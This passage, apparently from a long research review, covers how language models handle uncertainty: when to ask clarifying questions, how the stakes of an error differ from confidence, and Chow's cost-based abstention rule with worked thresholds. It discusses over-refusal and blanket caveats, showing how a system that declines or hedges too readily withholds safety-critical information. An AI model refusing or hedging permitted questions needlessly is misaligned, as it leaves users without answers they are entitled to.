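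They then tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Opus 4.7 and four small open models. In one test, each model picked one of four replies, two of which were appropriate. In the other, it wrote its own reply, and a jury of language models judged which strategy the reply mainly used. The table gives the average share of appropriate replies. The last column gives the calculated score for choosing one of the five strategies at random.

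| Preference | Appropriate strategies | Picking a reply | Writing a reply | Drawing by lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | Act on it | 90.3% | 83.1% | 20% |
| Uncertain | Ask, confirm, offer options | 82.4% | 36.9% | 60% |
| Revised | Ask, confirm, offer options, update | 83.5% | 47.9% | 80% |

When the user's preference was uncertain or revised, the models did worse than chance because they mostly kept acting on what they remembered. They did so in 59% of replies when the preference was uncertain and in 52% when the user had revised it. GPT-5.4 scored highest in both cases, at 62% and 68%.

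The models could carry out the other strategies. When the researchers told them which one to use, they used it on 95% of turns. Instructions and worked examples in the prompt helped less, because they tended to make the models more cautious everywhere. Worked examples raised the score for revised preferences by 4.7 points but lowered it for established ones by 3.4. Training helped more. On the four open models, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the overall score from 48.0% to 55.5%. Adding a reward for matching the model's internal representation of its strategy to people's choices raised it to 65.5%.

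These figures come from simulated users and don't reflect how serious an error is. Dey and colleagues' examples of changes include one from no dietary restrictions to a low-salt diet. Their scoring treats acting on the old diet the same as recommending the wrong kind of pastry, though only the first mistake is likely to affect anyone's health.

### When a question is worth asking

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule based on which actions would satisfy the user, rather than on how unsure the model is. If one action is acceptable under every preference the user might have, the model should take it. If each possible preference can be met but no single action suits them all, it should ask. If nothing satisfies the user's requirements, it should propose relaxing one of them. For example, a group looking for a flat may not have said which of two features matters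 more to them. If the same flat is best either way, the model does not need to ask.

When no action suits everyone, it also matters how bad a mistake would be. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) models people's decisions with expected regret, the average amount someone loses by acting now instead of with full information. Suppose a friend asks you to get a pot from the cabinet, and there are two cabinets, equally likely to be the right one. If opening the wrong one means a loss of 1 unit, the expected regret is 0.5. If you instead have to break down one of two doors with a sledgehammer, and the wrong choice means a loss of 100, the expected regret is 50. If asking takes effort worth 2 units, it is better to open a cabinet without asking but to ask about the door.

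In an experiment, about 120 people rated how likely they were to ask for clarification. Their ratings rose by about 20 points out of 100 when a second option made the request unclear, but by only 4.5 points when mistakes were costly.

Language models often fail to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. Su and Cardie tested ten older models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, on a sample of 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most models recognised 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether a question was ambiguous, but when they simply had to answer, they asked for clarification in at most about 5% of cases. The recognition rates partly reflect a tendency to call questions ambiguous, since most models were noticeably worse at recognising clear ones.

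Current models also have trouble choosing what to ask. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on tasks in a web browser. Simulated users rephrased each task in their own words and could answer questions about it. The share of requirements the models met fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the simulated users. The models asked 609 questions, fewer than one for every four runs, and only 24% of these concerned a requirement the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question was not enough to recover the loss. Some of the apparent failures, however, served the user well. In one run, the model drafted an offer to a freelancer and stopped before sending it, as the user wanted. The automatic check marked the task as failed, but the simulated user rated it five out of five.

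The opposite error appears when asking is one of the listed options. In the tests from *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, GPT-6 Astra made the right decision on 92.6% of 4,320 tasks, half of which called for action. It made 303 of its 321 errors on those tasks, an error rate of 14%, compared with under 1% on tasks that called for asking or proposing a change. In a related test on matched pairs of tasks, spelling out in the prompt what each kind of reply had to contain raised the share of pairs with both decisions right from 77% to 98%. A model's choices among listed options therefore can't be used to predict its habits in open conversation, and the personalization study found the same gap.

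Asking more often brings diminishing returns. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), researchers pushed a model that writes database queries to ask roughly ten questions per request. On average, 4.8 concerned a real ambiguity, 2.9 did not matter, and 1.8 were ones the user couldn't answer. Choosing questions better seems more promising. Before asking a question, the method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* estimates how much the answer would improve the result. On the ADAPT benchmark, it satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences, against 44% for a model trained specifically to clarify, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also scored about 6 points higher than a version that always asked.

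A model can also state an assumption and carry on. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from requests to three agents that search the web and write long reports. Leaving out the scope or the technical terms harmed the reports more than leaving out preferences about format or criteria. The agents usually did not notice that anything was missing. In three of four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than those in which the agent noticed nothing. Agents may notice mainly the worst gaps, so this does not show that stating assumptions is harmful. Stating an assumption also lets the reader see when the report answers a different question from theirs, a benefit the scores do not measure.

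### Cases on the boundary with wording

"Paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" are two names for the same drug, and for most readers it makes no difference which one a model uses. But a traveller with British tablets labelled paracetamol and American cold medicine labelled acetaminophen might take a full dose of each, thinking they were different drugs. The model can prevent this by giving both names, without having to ask the user anything. As with millilitres and teaspoons, semantic entropy would not detect the problem.

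A comma can change what the parties to a lease have agreed. "The tenant may not keep dogs which bark" forbids only dogs that bark, while "The tenant may not keep dogs, which bark" forbids all dogs. A model that is unsure whether the comma belongs there is unsure what the landlord and tenant want, so it should ask.

Doubt about which units the user wants is harmless in most recipes. A cup is about 237 ml in the United States and 250 ml in Australia, a difference too small to ruin pancakes. For the 12 kg child, "180 mg" and "7.5 ml" are the same dose only if the parent has the weaker syrup, so the choice of units depends on which bottle the parent has.

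Doubt about tone is harder to classify. If someone whose father died this morning asks which office to notify, a curt list and a gentle one can contain the same facts. Asking which tone they prefer would only burden them, so the model should be gentle by default. If someone writes that they see no reason to go on, the tone of the reply may affect whether they keep talking or call for help. Replies that differ in tone should then count as different answers, even if their factual claims are identical.

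### Can doubts about style be ignored?

It is tempting to conclude that a system can leave style to chance and save its caution for facts. The argument runs as follows.

1. A doubt about style is a doubt between phrasings with the same meaning.
2. Phrasings with the same meaning lead the reader to do the same thing.
3. If the reader does the same thing either way, the wrong choice costs little.
4. A system may ignore a doubt when the wrong choice costs little.

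So a system may ignore doubts about style.

The last premise is reasonable, because questions and caveats take up the user's time. The other three have exceptions. The comma in the lease looks like a matter of style but changes the meaning. The two names for paracetamol refer to the same drug, but a reader who does not know this may take a double dose. A curt reply may get a bereaved person to notify the right office and still hurt them.

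Defining style as whatever does not affect the meaning would save the first premise, but someone would then have to check whether each doubt could affect the meaning before calling it a doubt about style. The argument was supposed to make that check unnecessary.

A system can ignore a doubt between phrasings if this particular reader would be about equally well off with any of them. This rule covers most choices between synonyms, and between prose and a list. To apply it, the system has to estimate what the reader will do with each version and how bad the worst result could be. Li and colleagues propose a similar rule for actions in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*.

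## What an error costs, and whether a model can judge it

The stakes compare acting on a wrong answer with not acting on it, so we can write them as a difference between two outcomes:

stakes = value of the outcome with no answer − value of the outcome after someone acts on a wrong answer

A parent who gets no answer about the syrup may read the packet and give the right dose. A wrong answer would turn that good outcome into a bad one, so the stakes are high. Suppose instead that someone waiting for an ambulance asks how fast to press on the chest of a friend whose heart has stopped. If nobody would press otherwise, a somewhat wrong rate may do little extra harm. The stakes of a wrong answer are then low even though the situation is grave, and giving no answer may be the most dangerous choice.

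### What the stakes depend on

The same wrong answer can cost more or less depending on who asks, what they do with it, whether the act can be undone and whether anyone checks it first. As a rough formula:

expected cost of an error = chance that someone acts on it × chance that nobody catches it × harm that cannot be undone

Suppose a wrong dose would do 1,000 units of harm, on an invented scale, and anyone who got no answer would look the dose up. If a nurse gives the dose at once, the error does 1,000 units of harm. If a colleague checks every dose first and catches nine errors in ten, the expected harm falls to 100. If a student writes the same dose in an exam, the harm is a lost mark, which we can count as 1.

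Only an independent check reduces the harm from an error. If the colleague asks the same model, and the model repeats its mistakes, she will get the same wrong dose and approve it.

Whether an action can be undone matters most when a model acts as well as answers questions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, calls for extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In one of its examples, a user says "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it. The same misunderstanding would hardly matter if the assistant had moved the files to a folder. A system can therefore lower the stakes while still unsure what the user wants, for example by drafting an email instead of sending it.

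### Why confidence cannot supply the stakes

A well-calibrated confidence score might seem to be all that a cautious system needs. The argument that it is not enough has three premises.

1. Confidence estimates how likely an answer is to be correct.
2. Two answers can be equally likely to be wrong although one error would cost far more.
3. A rule that uses only confidence treats answers with equal confidence alike.

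So no such rule can be more careful with the answer whose error would cost more.

Suppose a model states the year paracetamol first went on sale and the dose per kilogram, each with 0.9 confidence, and is calibrated on both kinds of question. If a wrong year does 1 unit of harm and a wrong dose does 1,000, the expected harms are 0.1 and 100. Better calibration would not distinguish the two answers, because both confidence scores are already accurate.

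It is better to keep two numbers, one for the model's confidence and one for the harm an error would cause, and combine them when deciding what to do. If the model's doses are right nine times in ten but it is trained to report 0.6 because a wrong dose is dangerous, its confidence score is off by 0.3. A nurse who sees 0.6 also can't tell whether the model doubts the dose or is sure of it and is allowing for the danger.

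A more modest reply is that a model's confidence may be correlated with the stakes in practice. If dangerous questions were usually harder, low confidence would be a rough warning of danger. But high stakes could just as well accompany high confidence, because reference works repeat the facts people most need to get right, and a model may be surest of those.

### Topic as a substitute

A system that instead set its caution by topic, high for medicine and low for trivia, would be equally cautious with two people who asked the same question, even if an error would do far more harm in one case. Topic is easy to detect, though, and medical errors probably do more harm on average. A nursing student who is revising and a nurse about to give the dose might both ask, "What is a single dose of paracetamol for a 12 kg child?" The right answer and the model's confidence are the same for both, but a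 wrong answer would lose the student a mark and could harm the nurse's patient. The system would either burden the student with warnings or give the nurse too few.

The rule also fails on trivia. A mistake about the year an artist painted a picture may only lose someone a point in a pub quiz, but it could lose a bidder a great deal of money.

The model could not judge the stakes from the person's job either, because the nurse may be writing a quiz and the student may start on a ward this afternoon. The stakes depend on what the user does next, which, like the strength of the syrup, only the user can tell the model. "Are you about to give this?" may be the most useful question it can ask.

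Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Wrong with Confidence*. They asked five open-weight models, which anyone can download, 50 harmless safety questions, such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia. They asked each question in four ways: with no introduction, and as someone claiming to be a patient, a physician or a pharmacology researcher. The answers contained a safety caveat 90.8% of the time with no introduction, 99.2% for the patient, 94.4% for the physician and 89.6% for the researcher. The team had predicted that experts would get fewer caveats, but the results did not support this.

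The higher figure for patients does not show that the models judged the stakes. The patient version began with "I'm a patient who was just prescribed this", even when the question was about ladders, and the mention of a prescription may have prompted caution by itself. For this reason, Sadi and colleagues decline to interpret the higher figure. None of the four versions said what the person was going to do, and only 23 of the 249 answers to anonymous users lacked a caveat, so there was little room for caveats to become more common.

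### Models with equal error rates

Scoring whole models raises the same problem, because an error rate counts a wrong middle name and an invented court ruling as one error each. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) graded the errors that 21 open-weight models made on 10,000 questions, using a scale from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A language model wrote the questions, which covered eight fields, including law, history, geography and finance. The models used between 3 and 37 billion parameters for each token.

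| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct | |
| 1 | Minor imprecision | A wrong middle name |
| 2 | Moderate error | The wrong year for a major event |
| 3 | Major error | The wrong law in reply to a legal question |
| 4 | Major fabrication | An invented statute or court case |

Two language models, neither of them the model under test, scored each answer. If their scores were within a point of each other, the final score was their average. Otherwise, a third language model also scored the answer, and the final score was the median.

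Wang reports that models with the same accuracy can differ about tenfold in "catastrophic" errors, those scored 3 or higher. He also reports that scaling up can improve accuracy while making the remaining errors worse. Both claims rely largely on a formula from the study of earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b·m

Here N(m) is the number of errors with a score of at least m, and b is the rate at which errors become rarer as they get worse. Each extra point makes errors ten times rarer if b is 1 but only about three times rarer if b is 0.5, so severe errors are a larger share of the total when b is lower. Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had error rates within 5 percentage points of each other but clearly different values of b.

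The counts behind the formula give a less dramatic picture. These are the rates for seven of the models.

| Model | Answers with an error | Scored 3 or more, per million | Scored 3.5 or more, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.7% | 4,261 | 501 |
| Ministral-14B | 58.6% | 4,260 | 752 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 59.2% | 3,252 | 250 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7% | 9,750 | 500 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 57.9% | 5,507 | 2,503 |
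| Gemma-3-4B | 38.7% | 62,742 | 22,205 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.0% | 5,801 | 1,009 |

Wang's main example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which made catastrophic errors at the same rate even though their b values, 0.655 and 1.122, suggest that DeepSeek's errors are much worse. This may be because the method chooses a different starting score for each model. In the results for all 10,000 questions, it fitted DeepSeek's b to every error and Ministral's only to errors scored 2.5 or more, so the two values describe different parts of the scale.

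Among pairs of models whose error rates are within 5 points of each other, catastrophic errors differ by at most a factor of about 3.5. A tenfold gap appears only at 3.5 and above, for example between Mistral-Small-4 and Qwen3-Next. The table comes from about 4,000 questions per model, so that gap is ten answers compared with one.

A smaller version of the claim holds up. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B both made errors in about 60% of their answers, but Llama made about 39 catastrophic errors and Qwen about 13. Wang found 58 pairs of models with similar error rates whose rates of catastrophic error differed by more than chance would explain, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Someone choosing between two models would therefore want to know their rates of catastrophic error as well as their overall error rates.

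The claim about scaling is weaker. Among the 14 models that use all their parameters for every token, larger ones tended to have a lower b, with a rank correlation of −0.56, but the correlation became +0.84 when Wang fitted every model from a score of 1.5 upwards. In the table, the larger Gemma model makes more errors than the smaller one but less than a tenth as many catastrophic ones, the reverse of the claim on both counts. Even that comparison is doubtful, because the second judge often failed to return a score for small models. Only 95 of 4,000 answers from Phi-3.5-mini, one of the smallest, got two scores. Differences between large and small models may therefore partly result from grading them in different ways.

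### How far to trust the grading

The judges often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a single judge's scores had a reliability of 0.37, and the average of two judges' scores had a reliability of 0.55. Three human experts scored 519 of the answers, and their average was more reliable, at 0.85. The judges were also too harsh. A reviewer checked 340 answers that the judges had scored 2 and found that a third deserved 0 or 0.5. In a pilot with 100 answers, a human agreed with only 22% of the judges' catastrophic verdicts. The counts per million are therefore probably too high, though the experts and the judges ranked 15 models by b in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.89.

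The figure of 85 pairs comes from what Wang calls "human-consensus" scores for 186,521 answers. The judges' scores give 31. The paper documents human ratings for the 519 answers but does not explain how people came to score the rest, so 31 is the safer figure.

A larger problem for anyone interested in stakes is that the scale mostly measures how false an answer is. An invented book scores 4, while a wrong dose for a child would probably score 2.5 or 3, as a mistake about the main point of the question, even though it is the more dangerous error. The scale can't take account of what the reader does next because the questions have no reader. Wang's finding that fabrications are common among the worst errors is also partly circular, because the top two levels of the scale are fabrications by definition.

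### Judging stakes that nobody has stated

Users rarely say what a mistake would cost, so a system that adapts to the stakes usually has to infer them. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested whether this is possible for whole conversations. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded those rated 4 to 7 as ambiguous, along with any GPT-4o was unsure about. People who labelled part of the data agreed substantially with GPT-4o, sometimes more than with each other.

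The researchers then trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to predict these labels. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on new kinds of conversation. With false alarms limited to 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model they tried caught 55%. If 200 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would find 86 of them and raise 98 false alarms. It could help choose which conversations to examine more closely, but a system that relied on it to decide when to be careful would miss more than half of the high-stakes ones.

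Certain words also caused the probe to make errors. It classified a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score of a serious conversation. Discarding the ambiguous cases makes the task easier than it would be in use, since the question about the 12 kg child could fall in the middle of the scale when nobody says who is asking.

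A rating of the conversation is also little help in judging a particular error in it. A system that hedged everything in the parent's conversation about paracetamol would put the same warning on the year as on the dose.

A direct test would have both models and experts, such as pharmacists, rate how much harm each of a set of specific errors would do, but no published experiment of this kind is known. In Wang's data, which come closest, the scores from each of the three experts had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the model judges' scores, so models can roughly order answers by how wrong they are. It is still unknown whether they can order errors by how much harm they would do.

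### Whether caution follows the consequences

A model might recognise high stakes and still answer in the same way. A direct test would be to ask the same question twice, changing only the consequences, for instance with "I'm about to give this" in one version and "I'm writing a quiz" in the other, and compare how often the model hedges, abstains or asks a question before answering. The test would also need calm messages about serious matters and anxious ones about trivial matters, to separate the effect of the stakes from that of tone. No known experiment uses this design either.

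In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) kept the numbers fixed while changing the setting. They gave simulated predictions to nine models, from small open ones to GPT-5.4, and had them choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". A second list of seven phrases described how certain the prediction was. The high-stakes settings were floods, cancer and severe drug reactions, the medium-stakes one was a bet, and the low-stakes ones were restaurants and hikes to see the northern lights.

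The stakes had no consistent effect on how well the phrases followed the numbers. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood, and its score hardly changed between settings. This is desirable, because "likely" should mean the same about cancer as about the northern lights. But the score mainly measures whether stronger phrases go with higher numbers. A model could make every description one step more cautious in the cancer setting and keep nearly the same score, so the experiment doesn't show whether models hedge more when the stakes are higher.

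Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues, which found that models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If so, models do respond to something connected with the stakes, but they also respond to how worried the user sounds, and the people who may most need an explanation are less likely to get one.

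Other experiments combine a warning about consequences with an instruction to abstain. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) used a prompt with a warning of "extreme negative impacts" from any wrong answer and, in the same paragraph, an instruction to choose "I Don't Know" at the slightest doubt. In a stronger version, the user added that mistakes would lead to their imprisonment. If a model abstains more after such a prompt, it may be weighing the harm or just following the instruction.

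Even when no penalty for a wrong answer is stated, a model needs some confidence threshold for deciding whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that Gemma 3 27B abstained more often than not when its confidence fell below 38.6%. That threshold would make sense if a wrong answer lost about 0.6 times as much as a right answer gained. It may suit a quiz, but it would be reckless for a question about a child's medication dose. The estimate comes from 1,000 trials and does not show whether the threshold moves when the consequences change.

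Kalai and colleagues put the scoring rule in the question so that the model does not have to judge how serious an error is. Whoever writes the question must judge that instead. This is reasonable for an exam, but a parent asking about a feverish child will not state a penalty. Stating one may not be enough anyway, since *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that leading models rarely abstained even when a wrong answer lost them 100 points.

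### What OpenAI's guidelines ask for

Developers can also tell their models how to treat uncertainty, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec of October 2025. The document lists wrong medication doses among the mistakes a model may make even when it has understood the task. To reduce the harm from such mistakes, OpenAI recommends expressing uncertainty, limiting side effects and giving users the information to decide for themselves. For misunderstandings of the task, it recommends that the assistant consider which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's goals, and ask questions where appropriate. These recommendations fit the distinction between doubt about fact and doubt about preference quite well.

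OpenAI's guidance doesn't specify how much caution a given risk calls for. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, point out that it only ranks the outcomes, with a correct answer better than no answer and no answer better than a wrong one. That ranking is the same whether a wrong answer does a tenth as much harm as a right one does good or a thousand times as much, so a model can't use it to decide when to withhold an answer.

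*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, which means context can override it without an explicit instruction. A company that asks for short, confident replies in its shopping assistant might therefore switch off expressions of doubt, even for a customer who asks about the dose on a bottle of syrup. The rule against factual errors is stronger, and only an explicit instruction can override it. OpenAI says its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, so the document is evidence of what the company intends, not of how the models behave.

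### The cost of needless caution

The Model Spec also promises people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, which a model that refuses too readily fails to provide. Suppose a system declines to answer 100 questions on which its confidence is 0.9 and calibrated. It avoids 10 errors and withholds 90 correct answers. This is worthwhile only if one error does more harm than nine correct answers do good. That may well be true for questions about doses, provided that the parents then read the packet or ring a pharmacist. If they guess instead, the refusal may cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

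Caveats have less of a downside than refusals, but they lose their value when they appear everywhere. Suppose 5% of answers are dangerous to get wrong, and a model puts a caveat on 99% of those and 90% of the rest. A reader who sees a caveat should raise their estimate of the chance that the answer is dangerous to get wrong from 5% to about 5.5%. Sadi and colleagues measured rates about this far apart for patients and anonymous users.

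On the same study's factual questions, the models expressed doubt less often, but their doubt was not much more informative. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56. A reader who checked only the hedged answers would have missed three quarters of the mistakes.

Vagueness can do harm too. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues had nine models describe how certain a prediction was, all of them mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the numbers were. That is little help to a town deciding whether to evacuate before a flood. The researchers note that their scoring penalises this restraint, some of which may be appropriate in sensitive settings. Graders can also penalise caution wrongly, since some of the correct answers that Wang's judges marked as errors contained caveats.

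*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how people respond to well-placed and misplaced hedges. When the researchers used the known answers to hedge exactly the turns on which the worker was wrong, people accepted 34% of those turns instead of 59%, and their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. In another condition, the researchers used an automatic estimate of uncertainty to place the hedges. Misplaced hedges made people rate correct turns as less likely to be right, and acceptance of the errors that the estimate missed rose from 56% to 62%. That small rise may be due to chance, but it is consistent with people taking the absence of a hedge as a sign that the answer was safe.

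## Answering or abstaining at a threshold set by the cost

After a system estimates how likely an answer is to be correct and how much harm a wrong answer would do, it still needs a rule for deciding whether to answer. Papers on abstention usually credit the standard rule to Chow, who published it in 1970 in work on pattern recognition. The rule can be derived in one line of algebra, but it assumes exact probabilities, which no language model provides.

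### The rule

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the penalty. If an answer is correct with probability p, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p)L = p(1 + L) − L

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays when this figure is positive, that is, when

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold.

| Penalty L | Threshold | Highest acceptable chance of error |
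|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 in 4 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 1 in 10 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 1 in 20 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 1 in 101 |

With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so even a wild guess is worth making. Raising L from 19 to 100 raises the threshold by only 0.04 but cuts the acceptable chance of error to about a fifth of what it was.

An examiner can also reward abstention instead of punishing errors. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and abstaining scores t, the expected score for answering is p, the probability of being correct, so answering is better when p > t. Setting t = L/(1 + L) leads to the same decisions as a penalty of L for each error. Adding L to every score in the penalty scheme and dividing by 1 + L gives the reward scheme, and neither step changes which option scores best.

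In Chow's own version, as stated in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), an error carries a penalty of 1, a correct answer 0 and abstaining c. The system answers when p exceeds 1 − c. If c = 1/(1 + L), the threshold is again L/(1 + L). For L = 3, the three schemes look like this.

| | Correct | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, with a penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 |
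| Points, with a reward for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Costs, in Chow's version | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out that abstaining must score worse than a correct answer and better than an error. If it scored worse than an error, the system would answer everything. The schemes are equivalent for a system that maximises its expected score, but experiments are needed to show whether a language model behaves this way.

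### Where the penalty comes from

Outside an exam, L is a ratio between the stakes and what a correct answer adds:

L = (value of no answer − value after a wrong answer) / (value after a correct answer − value of no answer)

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 unit to both the nurse and the student in the earlier example. If a wrong answer to the nurse would cause 1,000 units of harm, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 0.999. If a colleague's check cuts the expected harm to 100 units, that threshold falls to 0.99. The model should answer the student whenever its confidence is above 0.5.

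For the person asking about chest compressions, L is close to 0, so the system should answer even when it is unsure.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the cost of abstaining as c(x), which can differ for every question x. The system then answers when p exceeds 1 − c(x). The mathematics therefore allows stakes to vary between questions, but estimating them is still the hard part.

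### Paying for a check

Often the system can also check its answer first, for example by searching a reference work. Suppose that checking deducts k points and shows whether the answer is correct, and that the system abstains if it is wrong. Checking is then worth p − k. This beats abstaining when p > k, and it beats answering at once when p < 1 − k/L. The best choices for k = 0.2 are as follows.

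| Penalty L | Abstain below | Check between | Answer unchecked above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.978 | 0.978 |
| 19 | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.998 | 0.998 |

At L = 19, a system that can't check its answers abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.95. A system that can check answers more questions overall but gives fewer unchecked answers.

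Some checks supply the right answer instead of a verdict on the first one, as when the parent reads out the strength of the syrup. Such a check is worth 1 − k however doubtful the first answer was, so abstaining is never best while k is below 1. The system should answer without asking only if its confidence is above 1 − k/(1 + L), which is 0.99 for L = 19 and k = 0.2.

An unreliable check is much less useful. If it catches only nine errors in ten, a system with L = 19 should abstain when its confidence is below 0.72 instead of 0.20, because too many wrong answers would pass the check.

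### Where calibration matters

The rule compares the threshold with the true probability of being correct, but the system has only its confidence as an estimate. An error in the estimate doesn't change the decision as long as the estimate and the true probability are on the same side of the threshold. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, the threshold is 0.8, so the decision is the same whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

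Suppose an answer is 90% likely to be correct and the system states 96%.

| Penalty L | Threshold | What the system does | What it should do | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Answer | Answer | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | Answer | Answer | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.90 | Answer | Either | 0 |
| 19 | 0.95 | Answer | Abstain | −1 |
| 100 | 0.990 | Abstain | Abstain | 0 |

The overstatement changes nothing at L = 1 or at L = 100, where even 0.96 is too low for the system to answer. At L = 19, the system predicts a gain of 0.2 points from answering but loses 1 point on average.

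Each mistake of this kind also loses more points when the stakes are high. The expected score for answering is (1 + L) × (p − threshold), so answering when p is 0.05 below the threshold loses on average 0.1 points at L = 1, 1 point at L = 19 and about 5 points at L = 100.

At L = 100, an answer that is 99.5% likely to be correct gains about half a point on average, and one that is 98.5% likely loses about half a point. Telling the two apart requires counting rare errors in a large sample. A thousand answers would contain about 5 errors in the first case and 15 in the second, but a hundred would usually contain two or fewer in either case.

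A low average calibration error is therefore little reassurance. In *Calibrated Triage, Not Autonomy*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) compared confidence scores on questions about medical images. P(True) gave a confidence above 0.8 to 41% to 45% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, while the best probe did so for 1% to 4%. On one dataset, rescaling P(True) reduced its calibration error from 0.32 to about the level of the trained probes. But the rescaling kept the answers in the same order, so a clinic could still accept almost none of them while keeping the error rate at 20% or less.

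For this reason, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* warns against using Chow's rule with estimated confidence scores. The alternative is to choose a threshold by counting errors on labelled questions, without treating the score as a probability.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of questions a system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those questions. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score ranks answers well, lowers selective risk too. The 200 invented answers from the earlier calibration example show this trade-off. The last three columns give the total score at different penalties.

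| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Selective risk | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40% | 15% | 56 | 32 | −40 |
| 0.75 | 70% | 21% | 80 | 20 | −160 |
| 0.55 | 90% | 27% | 84 | −12 | −300 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 30% | 80 | −40 | −400 |

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The best point on it is at 90% coverage when the penalty L is 1 and at 40% when L is 3. When L is 9, it is best to answer nothing. A system that used its own confidence scores to decide would still answer 80 questions at L = 9, because their score of 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.90. It would lose 40 points because only 85% of those answers are correct.

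The curve also shows how well the score ranks answers. With perfect ranking, these 200 answers would have a selective risk of 0 up to 70% coverage, since 70% of them are correct. The highest coverage that perfect ranking allows at a selective risk limit of r is the overall accuracy divided by 1 − r. For a limit of 20%, that is 0.70/0.80, or 87.5%.

If the score cannot rank answers at all, the curve is flat. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, imagines a model that is wrong 10% of the time and gives every answer the same confidence. No threshold could pick out a set of its answers with a 5% error rate. He argues that any rule based on confidence would accept all of the answers and so exceed any limit below 10%. This is slightly overstated, because a calibrated model would report 0.9 and a threshold of 0.95 would reject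 everything.

Chow also worked out how many errors each additional rejection prevents. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the cost of rejecting. If a system raises its threshold slightly above 0.60, the additional answers it withholds are about 40% likely to be wrong, so withholding 100 of them prevents about 40 errors. Just above 0.95, withholding another 100 prevents only about 5 errors and loses about 95 correct answers.

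A limit on selective risk applies to the average error rate over all the answers given, so it can allow individual answers that a threshold set by the cost would rule out. Suppose a system gives 900 answers that are each 99% likely to be correct and 100 that are each 60% likely. The expected number of errors is 49 in 1,000 answers, which satisfies a 5% limit. At L = 19, where a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 19, the 900 answers earn an expected 720 points but the other 100 lose 700, so under Chow's rule the system would withhold those 100.

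### A method that guarantees an error rate

One way to keep the error rate within a limit is to try several thresholds on labelled questions and choose the most permissive one that meets the limit. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) similarly tunes its thresholds on held-out questions and claims no formal guarantee. A threshold chosen this way may have met the limit by luck, in which case its error rate will be higher on new questions.

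Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, add a safety margin. Their three-step procedure closely follows one that Wang, Duan and colleagues published as *COIN* (2026).

1. Run the model on labelled questions and record an uncertainty score for each answer and whether it was correct.
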